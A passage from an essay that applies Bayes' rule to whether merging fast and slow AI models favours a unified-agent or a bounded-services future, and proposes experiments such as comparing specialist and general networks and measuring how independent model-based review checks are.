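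Merging fast and slow models removed little independence here. V3 and R1 came from the same base model, so neither could ever serve as an independent check on the other. Most of the independence was lost before hybrid reasoning, through an earlier form of consolidation in which developers began building many products on one base model.

### How far the evidence should move anyone

In one possible future, the unified one, a few general agents with broad, lasting goals do most of AI's important work. In another, the services future, AI does this work as bounded tasks for clients. The probability that developers would merge their fast and slow models might be, say, 0.8 in the unified future and 0.6 in the services future. The second number is also high because companies that sell bounded services want to spend less on machines too.

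Bayes' rule gives the probability of the unified future after one has seen the merging. For someone who thought the two futures equally likely, it is

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.57

The merging therefore moves this person from 50 to 57 per cent, and would move someone who began at 20 per cent to 25. Both should adjust their estimates a little, but neither has a reason to give up their view.

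The result depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, and much of the disagreement about consolidation is about the second, the chance of merging in a services future. Someone who believes that services need separate networks might put that chance at only 0.3, which would move even odds to 73 per cent against a services future. That estimate restates the fourth premise as a number, and Drexler's definition is a good reason to reject it.

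Counting each developer as new evidence would also be a mistake. Five independent cases with the same probabilities would raise a probability of 50 per cent to 81 per cent, but Anthropic, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Qwen and Google work with similar methods, face similar costs and study each other's products. If one of them found merging worthwhile, the others were likely to as well, whichever future is coming.

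Qwen's temporary split shows how unstable conclusions from such evidence can be. With the same numbers, the chance that a developer keeps its models separate is 0.2 in the unified future and 0.4 in the services future, so in July 2025 Qwen's decision alone would have lowered the probability of the unified future from 50 to 33 per cent. Qwen later reversed the decision, and the trouble with training data that Lin describes has little to do with either future.

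### Observations that would tell more

An observation is good evidence if it is likely in one future and unlikely in the other. The probabilities in the table are only illustrative, but they show how much stronger some evidence could be than the merging of fast and slow models.

| Observation | Probability in the unified future | Probability in the services future | Even odds for the unified future move to |
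|---|---|---|---|
| Developers merge fast and slow models | 0.8 | 0.6 | 57% |
| General networks beat specialists of the same size at the specialists' own tasks | 0.7 | 0.4 | 64% |
| One continuous agent clearly beats a set of bounded services on long projects at the same cost | 0.8 | 0.3 | 73% |
| Large companies give AI systems open-ended goals, permanent memory and no routine human approval | 0.7 | 0.1 | 88% |
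| Customers routinely pay for checks by models with a different training history | 0.3 | 0.7 | 30% |

Qwen's separate models were also newer and better trained, so a test of specialists would have to avoid those differences. A developer could take two copies of one base model, train one only on legal work, say, and the other on legal work and twenty other tasks, and give both the same amount of legal training. If the second copy did at least as well on legal work, specialisation would have no advantage in quality, and the only reasons left for a separate network would be size, speed and access.

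Researchers could test Ngo's central claim by giving one network a project that takes a skilled person several weeks, such as designing a clinical trial. In one version, a single agent would do the whole project and remember everything it had done. In the other, the same network would receive a series of limited tasks, each with a written brief and only the information it needed. It would do each task with no memory of the others, and people or a simple program would combine the results. Because both versions would use the same weights and budget, any difference in quality would come from dividing the work, which is what Ngo and Drexler disagree about.

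How companies use AI would be even more informative, though harder to observe. The number of networks behind a product matters less than whether a job has an end, what the system remembers afterwards, how much it can spend, and who can stop it. A company could publish these limits for its agents without revealing anything about their weights. If the limits loosened year after year while the systems' official job descriptions stayed the same, that would favour Gwern's and Ngo's predictions, even in a market full of specialist models.

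The independence of checks is easier to measure. A tester could plant known faults in programs or contracts and have three models look for them, one with the same weights as the author model, one a further-trained copy and one from another developer. The tester would then compare the share of faults that the author model and each reviewer both miss with the share expected if their mistakes were independent. If the further-trained copy came close to independence, Drexler's answer from 2023 would hold up, and a single network could provide much of the checking he wanted. If it missed nearly everything the author model missed, a customer who needed an independent second opinion would have to get it from a different network.
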